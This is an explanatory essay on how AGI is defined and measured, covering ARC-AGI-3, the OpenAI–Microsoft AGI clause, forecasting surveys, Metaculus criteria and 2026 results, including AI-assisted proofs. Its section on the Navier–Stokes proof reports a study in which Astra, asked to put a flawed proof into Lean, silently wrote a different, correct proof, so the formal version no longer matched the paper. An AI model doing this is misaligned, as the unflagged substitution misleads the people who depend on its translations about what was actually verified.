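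The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, paying them a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. Ten people attempted each game, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten completed every level, and developers reworked those that fell short. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how it selected them. The human action count for each level also comes only from players who completed that level. If eight people failed to finish a game, the machine's action count on the last level is compared only with those of the other two, which is a harder standard than the typical adult's performance.

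### As efficient in what?

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, currently counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can, and do so "as efficiently as a human can". It rejects the popular definition of AGI as automating most economically valuable work. It calls such automation a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because enough training can produce skill without much ability to learn.

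Whether a machine learns as efficiently as people do depends on which resource is measured. The ARC-AGI-3 games count only actions, so a model can compute for any length of time between moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves. The run on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models cost about $17,300, or $315 a game. That is about 25 times the roughly $13 that human testers received per game attempted, before bonuses.

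Action counts also leave out whatever a system practised before the test. Chollet's formula includes this practice in the denominator, but nobody can measure it exactly for a large model. The foundation tries to control it by keeping games secret and making them unlike the public ones. This has become harder because a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own answers and train on the successes. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's numerical colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

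### Adaptable rather than general

In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, proposed keeping the emphasis on learning but dropping the word "general". Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, defines the alternative as a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

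Like Majumdar, they deny that people are general, and they think we only seem so because we don't notice what we can't do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but loses easily to ordinary computers. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem, and they point out that a system with limited resources has less for each task as it takes on more tasks. They would not expect one machine to be the best at both predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry.

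Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but few people who talk about AGI mean a machine that can handle every possible problem. Chollet acknowledges that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but they seem to object more to the word than to the idea.

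Their proposal doesn't give up much breadth either. A system that can learn to beat people at everything people do must be at least as versatile a learner as a person, even if each copy then specialises, as people do. The larger difference from Chollet is in what "speed" could mean. Suppose one system masters a game after a hundred rounds spread over a week, and another masters it after a million simulated rounds overnight. The second is faster by the clock, but on Chollet's account the first is probably more intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues speak favourably of learning by self-play and simulation, but they don't say how fast a system must learn, and they don't define "useful".

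### Are puzzles a fair sample of learning?

ARC-AGI tests one part of learning in isolation. A new claims clerk, by contrast, reads the manual, asks a colleague, draws on years of schooling and takes months to become good. ARC-AGI deliberately removes nearly all of this, because language and schooling are prior knowledge and would make the comparison unfair. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skill efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that.

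Whether the isolated part predicts the rest is an empirical question. Chollet's guidelines call for a statistical check that success on a benchmark correlates with success on real-world tasks. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats ARC-AGI as a diagnostic reference rather than a standard for what reasoning should be. It suggests changing a puzzle in controlled ways to see whether a solver's behaviour changes when the underlying rule changes, but not when only the surface changes. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collects 144 successful playthroughs of the public games by 64 people who thought aloud, and pairs each person's actions with their words. Researchers can compare these with the records of language models to see whether models and people explore and plan in similar ways.

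When the games came out, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward AGI. The foundation later called Astra's results meaningful progress but did not claim that the model was AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. This position is reasonable, but it means that failing the test is more informative than passing it. A system that can't learn a ten-minute game clearly can't learn everything a person can, but a system might learn a hundred such games and still be very bad at learning to run a business.

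### Must a useful machine learn cheaply?

Every person has to learn a trade from the beginning, but a company can train a model once and copy it. If training costs $100 million and ten million people use the model, that is $10 per user, and the users may not care that the model needed a thousand times as much practice as they would have. Inefficient learning is therefore often good enough for common, stable work such as translation or bookkeeping.

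Large-scale training works less well where there is little to practise on. One firm's claims procedure may exist nowhere else, change every year and matter to only twenty employees, so nobody will pay for a large training run. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that current reasoning models can automate a field if their training covers it well and the answers can be checked exactly. The paper adds that people's ability to reason, by contrast, is not bound by what they know about a field. That is an exaggeration, since doctors reason better about illness than lawyers do, but a lawyer could retrain as a doctor without first working through every case on record.

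## How do contracts, surveys and forecasting questions define AGI?

OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed that some of Microsoft's rights would end when OpenAI built AGI, and thousands of people have forecast when AGI will arrive. Contracts and forecasts both need a definition that someone can apply on a particular day, to stop a payment or score a forecast. These definitions mostly describe the work a machine can do or its test results, and usually ignore how much practice it needed, which is central to Chollet's definition.

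### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "autonomous" excludes a tool that a person has to steer, while "most" allows for some failures. The theorem prover that forgets everything overnight could therefore qualify if most paid work turned out not to need learning on the job. Programming counts only as one kind of paid work among many.

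The charter doesn't explain how to measure "most". One could count jobs, hours or wages, and the decision to include physical work would greatly affect whether a system without a body qualifies. A measure based on value would also change with prices. Suppose an economy has two kinds of work, each worth $50 billion a year, and a machine comes to outperform people at the first kind. By value, that is half of all the work. If competition then cuts the price of that work until it brings in only $5 billion a year, the machine outperforms people at about 9% of the work by value (5/55), although it is as capable as before.

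A promise in the charter also depends on this definition. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to forecast whether another project will meet a definition that is hard to apply even to a finished system.

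### The Microsoft clause

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected the public statements about the agreement. In July 2019 OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The original agreement seems to have defined AGI, although Huxiu's commentary claims that the contract never spelled out what the term meant. The court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the 36-page contract public. Its definition, as quoted in techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), is the charter's wording in the singular.

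OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had met this standard. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* reports that a system the board judged to be AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licences. OpenAI could thus end some of Microsoft's rights by applying a standard that nobody had said how to measure.

In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage that Willison quotes, the companies' 2023 agreement treats AGI as achieved only when OpenAI has developed systems that can generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors are entitled to, about $100 billion. Accounts differ on how this fits with the charter's wording. The Decoder describes the profit test as an extra requirement on top of outperforming people at most work, while Huxiu describes it as a second trigger. The companies'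 own statements from 2025 and 2026 don't include the $100 billion figure, so it rests on The Information's reporting.

A profit test is a poor measure of general ability. If three companies had equally capable systems, they might undercut one another until none of them earned much. But a narrow system that designed very successful drugs could conceivably earn $100 billion without being able to do anything else. The reported test is also less definite than the number suggests, because somebody would have to judge whether systems *can* generate the profits. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029, so earning the full amount could take many years, but somebody might judge its systems capable of earning it much sooner.

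In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The companies had opposite interests in the panel's decision because a verified declaration would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, reportedly about 20% of revenue, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Transformer also found it unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, but did not reveal the definition.

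Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI published the new terms on 27 April.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | Licence no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
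| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Huxiu attributes both end dates to the April amendment, but the 2032 date was already in the October agreement. The April amendment ended Microsoft's exclusivity without anyone declaring AGI, and gave the payments an end date "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge concluded the same. The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, so this is an inference, though a strong one. Huxiu reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported it in September 2026 by telling reporters that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement.

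Neither company publicly applied the clause in the almost seven years it lasted. A fixed date such as the end of 2030 is attractive when billions of dollars are at stake, because the companies don't need an expert panel to confirm that it has passed.

### What the surveys ask

Surveys of AI researchers can use more demanding definitions because no payments depend on them. AI Impacts, a research group, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is far stricter than the charter's definition, which requires machines to do only most work and doesn't mention cost. AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

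The latest median dates, which researchers gave in 2023, are 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND. In a survey one year before, the medians were 2060 and 2164, so the first date became 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier.

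The 69-year gap between the two dates is strange. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. The RAND report, which language models mostly drafted and its researchers then checked and revised, attributes the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But Katja Grace and colleagues, who published the survey as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both cases. More likely, people answer differently when they picture whole jobs than when they picture tasks. Sarma and colleagues themselves report that asking about the same definition in different ways can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

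The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. It defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This resembles the "expert" level in the Google DeepMind scale, applied to all these occupations at once. In the institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

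Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree by then that AGI exists was 80%. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (half of 80%). Their chance would reach 50% only later, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. "Experts expect AGI in 2050" is therefore wrong, or at least leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

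The AI Impacts dates are also conditional, because the survey asks people to assume that science continues without major disruption. A war that destroyed most of the world's chip factories might delay machine intelligence by decades, but a researcher could ignore this possibility when answering.

### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, lists separate questions about the first "weakly general" and the first "general" AI system. People often call them the weak and strong AGI questions. Both replace the idea of general intelligence with a short list of tests that one system must pass.

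The weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), originally required a system to pass a text-only imitation test, score at least 90% on sentences with hard-to-resolve pronouns, score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college admissions exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. None of these conditions involves writing programs.

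The strong question does include programming. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, gives a full version of its conditions:

- Pass a two-hour imitation test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges are trying to expose the machine.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people. The system may use suitable robotic equipment.
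- Answer questions from many fields with at least 90% accuracy on average and at least 75% in every field.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark on the first attempt.

A single system has to do all of this. It must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its exam answers and to report on its progress while building the car. This requirement is meant to exclude separate systems that are merely connected, such as a chatbot, a coding tool and a factory robot.

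The criteria have become easier to meet in one respect. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* keeps the 90% average but drops the 75% minimum for each field. The question set covers 57 subjects, so a system that scored 30% in one and 92% in all the others would average about 91%, which would pass the newer version but not the older one. A high average can now hide a serious weakness, as it can with the average scores that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

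Hendrycks led the work on both the exam questions and APPS, but programming isn't among the ten abilities in his later definition of AGI. A machine that can't program could therefore be an AGI under his definition, but not under the one that uses his work for half its tests.

### Has any system met the coding condition?

The *APPS* page in a British government collection of AI tests lists 3,000 interview-level problems for evaluation. To meet the condition, a system would have to solve 2,700 of them with its first program. This is much harder than solving them when several attempts are allowed. A system with a 60% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt would solve about 99% of them within five independent attempts (1 − 0.4⁵), but only 60% on the first.

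No accepted result settles whether a system has reached 90%. Even the best score on the easier, introductory problems is hard to establish. A 2022 Metaculus question about that score closed in September 2025 and was due to resolve by the end of that year, but it was still unresolved in June 2026, probably because developers have stopped reporting APPS scores and moved on to benchmarks based on real software projects. The leading models are probably close to or above 90%, since short, self-contained problems with automatic tests are well suited to training with verifiable rewards, but that inference alone is not enough to report the condition as met.

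Assembling the car, however, requires physical manipulation, so a language model could write excellent instructions for it and still fail. Metaculus still listed the strong question as open in the second half of 2026, so it had not accepted any system as meeting all four conditions.

Such a system might not have to build the car in public, because the question can also resolve through a confident and credible statement from the developers that an existing system meets the conditions, or through a vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Even a definition based on concrete tests can therefore depend on a small panel's judgement, as the Microsoft contract did.

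### The automated coder

Some forecasters use a milestone based only on programming, the automated coder, which is an AI system that can take over an AI company's programming work. It interests them because automated programming might speed up AI research.

An automated coder must do much more than meet the coding condition in the strong Metaculus question. That condition uses interview problems, which are short and clearly specified, whereas a company's engineers maintain large bodies of code, interpret vague requests and diagnose unexpected failures. A system could therefore pass the strong question without being an automated coder. Either milestone could come first, because the strong question also requires assembling a model Ferrari and passing for a person, which are not part of a programming team's work.

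A version of this idea appeared in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, though that date may not be their median forecast.

Sarma and colleagues use similar milestones as warning signs. They say forecasters should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. People can observe both without agreeing on a definition of AGI, although observing the second would depend heavily on information from the companies.

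### Comparing the dates

| Target | Source of the estimate | Date | Programming | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | *AI 2027* scenario, 2025 | March 2027 | The whole test | No |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, second half of 2026 | September 2027 | Not required | No |
| General AI | Metaculus, second half of 2026 | November 2030 | Interview problems | Model car |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | One task among all | Yes |
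| AGI, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | 2050 | One occupation among many | No |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 | One occupation among all | Yes |

Definitions account for some of the spread in dates. The two Metaculus dates, from Metaculus' own list of questions, are three years apart even though they come from the same site at the same time. The strong question requires more. The dates for machine intelligence and full automation come from one survey of one profession, so optimism about technology can't explain much of the difference between them.

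But definitions can't explain all of the difference. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would also meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, or come very close, since desk jobs are a subset of all work. A consistent forecaster would therefore expect high-level machine intelligence to arrive no earlier than the institute's AGI. Yet the surveyed researchers' median date for it was three years earlier than the date the institute's experts gave for their easier target, and those experts' plain median is later still. Wording may explain some of this. The rest is probably disagreement about how fast AI will progress, which is especially notable because the researchers answered in 2023, when the available systems were much weaker.

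Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also change while the question stays almost the same. In February 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By October it had moved to June 2033, and in March 2026 it was September 2032, before it moved back to November 2030. Dropping the 75% minimum might have brought the date forward slightly, but it can't explain a swing of about three years in each direction. The latest forecast is still very uncertain, with a one-in-four chance of a date before March 2028 and the same chance of one after October 2036.

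Some differences between published dates come from the choice of statistic rather than from definitions or the expected speed of progress. Manifold's copy of the strong question has shown an expected date of 2036, but this is an average, and a few very late possibilities can make an average much later. If a forecaster gave equal chances to 2028, 2030 and 2060, the median would be 2030 and the average would be 2039.

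Medians from separate questions are also not always consistent. Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weak AGI. Adding this to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for strong AGI, which is supposedly easier to achieve than superintelligence. The dates partly reflect different groups, since only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for strong AGI, and medians can't simply be added.

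Agreeing on one definition would remove some of these puzzles, but Sarma and colleagues conclude that substantial disagreement would remain. They observe that people with similar training, the same employers and the same data often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

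## Have the systems of 2026 reached AGI by any of these definitions?

The systems of 2026 easily meet the loosest definition of AGI, as did those of 2023. They don't meet the strictest definitions, because no machine can yet learn all the physical work that people do. Most definitions are somewhere in between, and for many of those nobody has run the test, though prominent people have announced results anyway.

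### Who says AGI has arrived

In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that language models were already general enough to count as AGI. Agüera y Arcas also told Musser that language models, unlike people, have no clean separation between language and reasoning, so one can ask them to do almost anything. In people, brain damage can take away speech but leave mathematics and chess intact.

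In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here. According to R&D World, he had in mind an AI agent that creates a viral app worth a billion dollars, which then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A single hit app is a strange threshold for AGI, because apps sometimes become popular by luck. If millions of agents each released one, a single success would be weak evidence of their ability. Semafor reported at about the same time that Mark Gubrud, the physicist who invented the term, also thought AGI had arrived.

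Huang repeated the claim in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but this time he gave no definition. He posted that "AGI has arrived" and that 400,000 more graphics chips, which Nvidia sells, were coming online next, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in the spring that he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer. According to Live Science, he told reporters at the Astra launch on 3 September that people might look back and decide that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that, when pressed, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives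 AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company did not make this claim in its launch materials. Brockman's spring description is more useful because, unlike a "spiritual concept", it can be tested.

### Who says it hasn't

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, set out his reasons in an October 2025 lecture. He called the models "deeply flawed imitators" and said people credit them with understanding because of a tendency to treat programs as if they had human abilities. His main argument is that models often fail when a problem differs from their training, and he gave examples such as a model that drew five hands when asked for three. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count against the strongest version of this argument, though the lecture came eleven months before Astra and Marcus may have newer examples.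 He also doubts that AGI is the right goal and prefers specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules.

Yann LeCun objects that AI still falls short of humans in learning and in dealing with the physical world. When an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, Elon Musk said it showed that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied, in a post that NDTV (2026) quotes, that there are still no fully self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data. He also said that no robot can come close to what an 8-year-old can do without prior training.

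One reader answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a fair point under Chollet's definition, which counts prior knowledge as well as practice. But 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, so even if all of them were spent driving, a billion hours would be 10,000 times as much. Another reader pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying customers, but LeCun was talking about "level 5", the top of the industry's scale, which means driving anywhere a person could. Both sides could be right about the cars and still disagree about AGI, because many definitions exclude physical skills.

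Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. This is an odd objection, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would meet most definitions of AGI, including his own original goal of broad, human-level ability. His other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, is more serious. Joscha Bach, who wants a system that learns from far less data, also objects to the vast computing power that models use for even the simplest query.

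### The tests people have proposed

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research organisation, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have suggested. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that there are no direct results for Astra on many of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

For Turing's imitation game, the Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models. That is reasonable, since a later model in the same series can probably hold a conversation at least as well. The Society gives the same kind of evidence for the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by originating something its designers cannot explain. This test is poorly suited to neural networks, because even a bad poem might pass when nobody can trace in detail how a large model arrives at a particular sentence.

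Several of the tests require a body, so Astra can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or attempt the Piaget-MacGyver Room, where a machine must solve new problems using whatever is in the room. The Society also lists robotics benchmarks and Waymo's comparisons of its driverless cars with human drivers, but those results belong to other systems. Astra could presumably pass many of the written exams in the robot student test, but a degree also requires a student to build on one term's work in the next. Nilsson's employment test would require results from whole occupations. The Society's list also includes a test that automatically generates interactive environments and adjusts to the machine's speed and level. The ARC-AGI-3 games are the closest test to this that Astra has taken.

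Computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because the "G" stands for "general" (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, 2026).

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, came up with ten tests instead. They made a bet at 10:1 odds on whether AI could do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, with Brundage taking the optimistic side. Marcus and Brundage chose the following tasks:

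1. Watch a new film and explain its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary-language description.
7. Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.
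8. Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar.
9. Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Readers of the bet objected that tasks 7 to 9 are beyond nearly everyone. A system must do eight of the ten tasks, so it has to succeed at at least one of those three, and by that standard almost no human has general intelligence. Another reader worried that the rules might accept a lucky success, such as one legal brief that happened to contain no invented cases.

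The public evidence on Astra covers parts of the list. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to task 4, although its games are much simpler than commercial ones. Task 6, the only one about programming, requires reliability over a long program, which a high score on shorter coding problems doesn't establish. Nobody has shown that Astra can write a prize-worthy book or screenplay.

### Paid work

OpenAI's charter and Brockman's spring description both describe AGI by the work it can do, so benchmarks built from real jobs are the most direct evidence of whether a system meets either one. Three of the best-known benchmarks measure very different things.

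OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and others in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model matched or beat the expert in a little under half of the comparisons. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animation, architecture and game design. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's version. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

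Those results are for 2025 models, so we can't be sure from them how Astra would do, but the gap between them shows how much scores depend on the test. A GDPval task comes with a clear brief and the necessary files, and the output is usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation. A freelance project is typically longer and may involve many kinds of file, and one broken part can make the whole project unacceptable.

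OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can use ordinary computer software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6%, at about 40 minutes per task, on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. Both scores include partial credit, so they don't mean the models finished about 70% of the tasks.

The scoring method can make the same system look nearly competent or nearly useless. Suppose every project has 20 parts, and a system has an independent 85% chance of getting each part right. With partial credit, it would score 85% on average. If clients rejected any project with a mistake, it would succeed on less than 4% of projects (0.85²⁰).

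Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional tasks in real software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of carrying out workflows with several steps. The AutomationBench score is more than double that of OpenAI's previous model, but still below 50%. OpenAI's own table shows Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench but behind it, by 57.2% to 65.0%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

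OpenAI's table compares Astra only with other models, but the charter requires a system to *outperform humans*. A skilled office worker might score 60% on these tests, or 95%. Without a human comparison, the scores can't show that Astra meets the charter's definition, and the AutomationBench result makes it unlikely that Astra does.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The theorem prover that can't learn an insurance job no longer seems very hypothetical. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems that carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

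An unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than Astra found the proof. About 10,000 copies worked together in the group that succeeded, and they reached a solution about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. The effort on this problem used about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that models produce), which would cost $6.5 million at Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. This is hardly the compact reasoner that Bach wants, but no person had solved the problem. The agents weren't entirely autonomous, since OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents to the promising ones and had software pass the best ideas between groups.

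Astra translated the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, which took another 17 hours. In Lean, the statement of a theorem works like a specification and the proof is a program that must satisfy it. A small checking program, the kernel, rejects any step that doesn't follow. The kernel can't check whether the Lean statement expresses the original problem, so somebody also has to confirm that.

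An accepted Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, Astra quietly wrote a correct proof instead. They found similar mismatches between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version. For example, one estimate needs four extra derivatives of a function in the paper but five in the nearest Lean version, so the Lean result is weaker.

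Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the theorem has probably been proved, but the written explanation still needs ordinary review. The mismatch also counts against Astra on the last Marcus-Brundage task, because converting a published proof presumably means converting that particular proof, and Astra sometimes substitutes another.

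The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compiled without errors and that its main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

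Alpöge chose the approach by steering the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude then "far outpaced me". He admits that he doesn't fully understand the result. The Clay Institute hadn't decided by early December whether to award him the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

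| Result | System | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | Unreleased OpenAI model; Astra wrote the Lean version | Lean accepts the proof, but it doesn't match the written paper |
| Yang–Mills theory (physics), half of the prize problem | Unreleased OpenAI model | A committee that OpenAI convened accepted the Lean version on 10 November |
| Riemann hypothesis | Internal version of Claude, with Alpöge | Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November |
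| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI assistance | No outside check by 22 November |

Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes the Yang–Mills committee's decision. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports the status of the newest Navier–Stokes claim. That proof also depends on a numerical certificate that its authors had not released when they posted it.

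Astra made none of these discoveries. Its best-documented contribution is a smaller one, helping to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous bound of 240. An AGI has to be a single system, and as the AGI Society argues, abilities spread over several systems are not abilities of any one of them. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the models behind the proofs are also good at office work.

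The proofs do weaken the complaint that AI can't produce anything new, but they provide much less evidence about the breadth of its abilities. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the intelligence behind them might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so a model could settle the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. Models can also use Lean to check every attempted proof automatically, but there is no comparable check for a wedding plan.

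### The definitions one by one

Memory is still hard to judge. OpenAI has given Astra an experimental way to keep notes and search its earlier work when it runs out of room for text. As with the notes file in the insurance office, whether this counts as memory depends on whether we test the model or the whole product.

The table applies each definition to the strongest evidence from any one system, as of early December 2026.

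| Definition | Nearest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Can do open-ended tasks without direct training (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Language models since 2023 | Met |
| Passes Turing's imitation game | Earlier GPT models | Untested on Astra |
| Equals a well-educated adult in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5's 57% | Untested on Astra |
| Exceeds the human median in ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Only hypothetical profiles | Untested |
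| Learns every human skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | Astra's ARC-AGI-3 games; nothing similar for physical skills | Not met |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench, with no human comparison | Probably not met |
| Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation (Forecasting Research Institute) | Benchmarks covering some occupations | Untested, but unlikely |
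| Does every task better and more cheaply than people (AI Impacts) | No robot with a child's physical skills | Not met |
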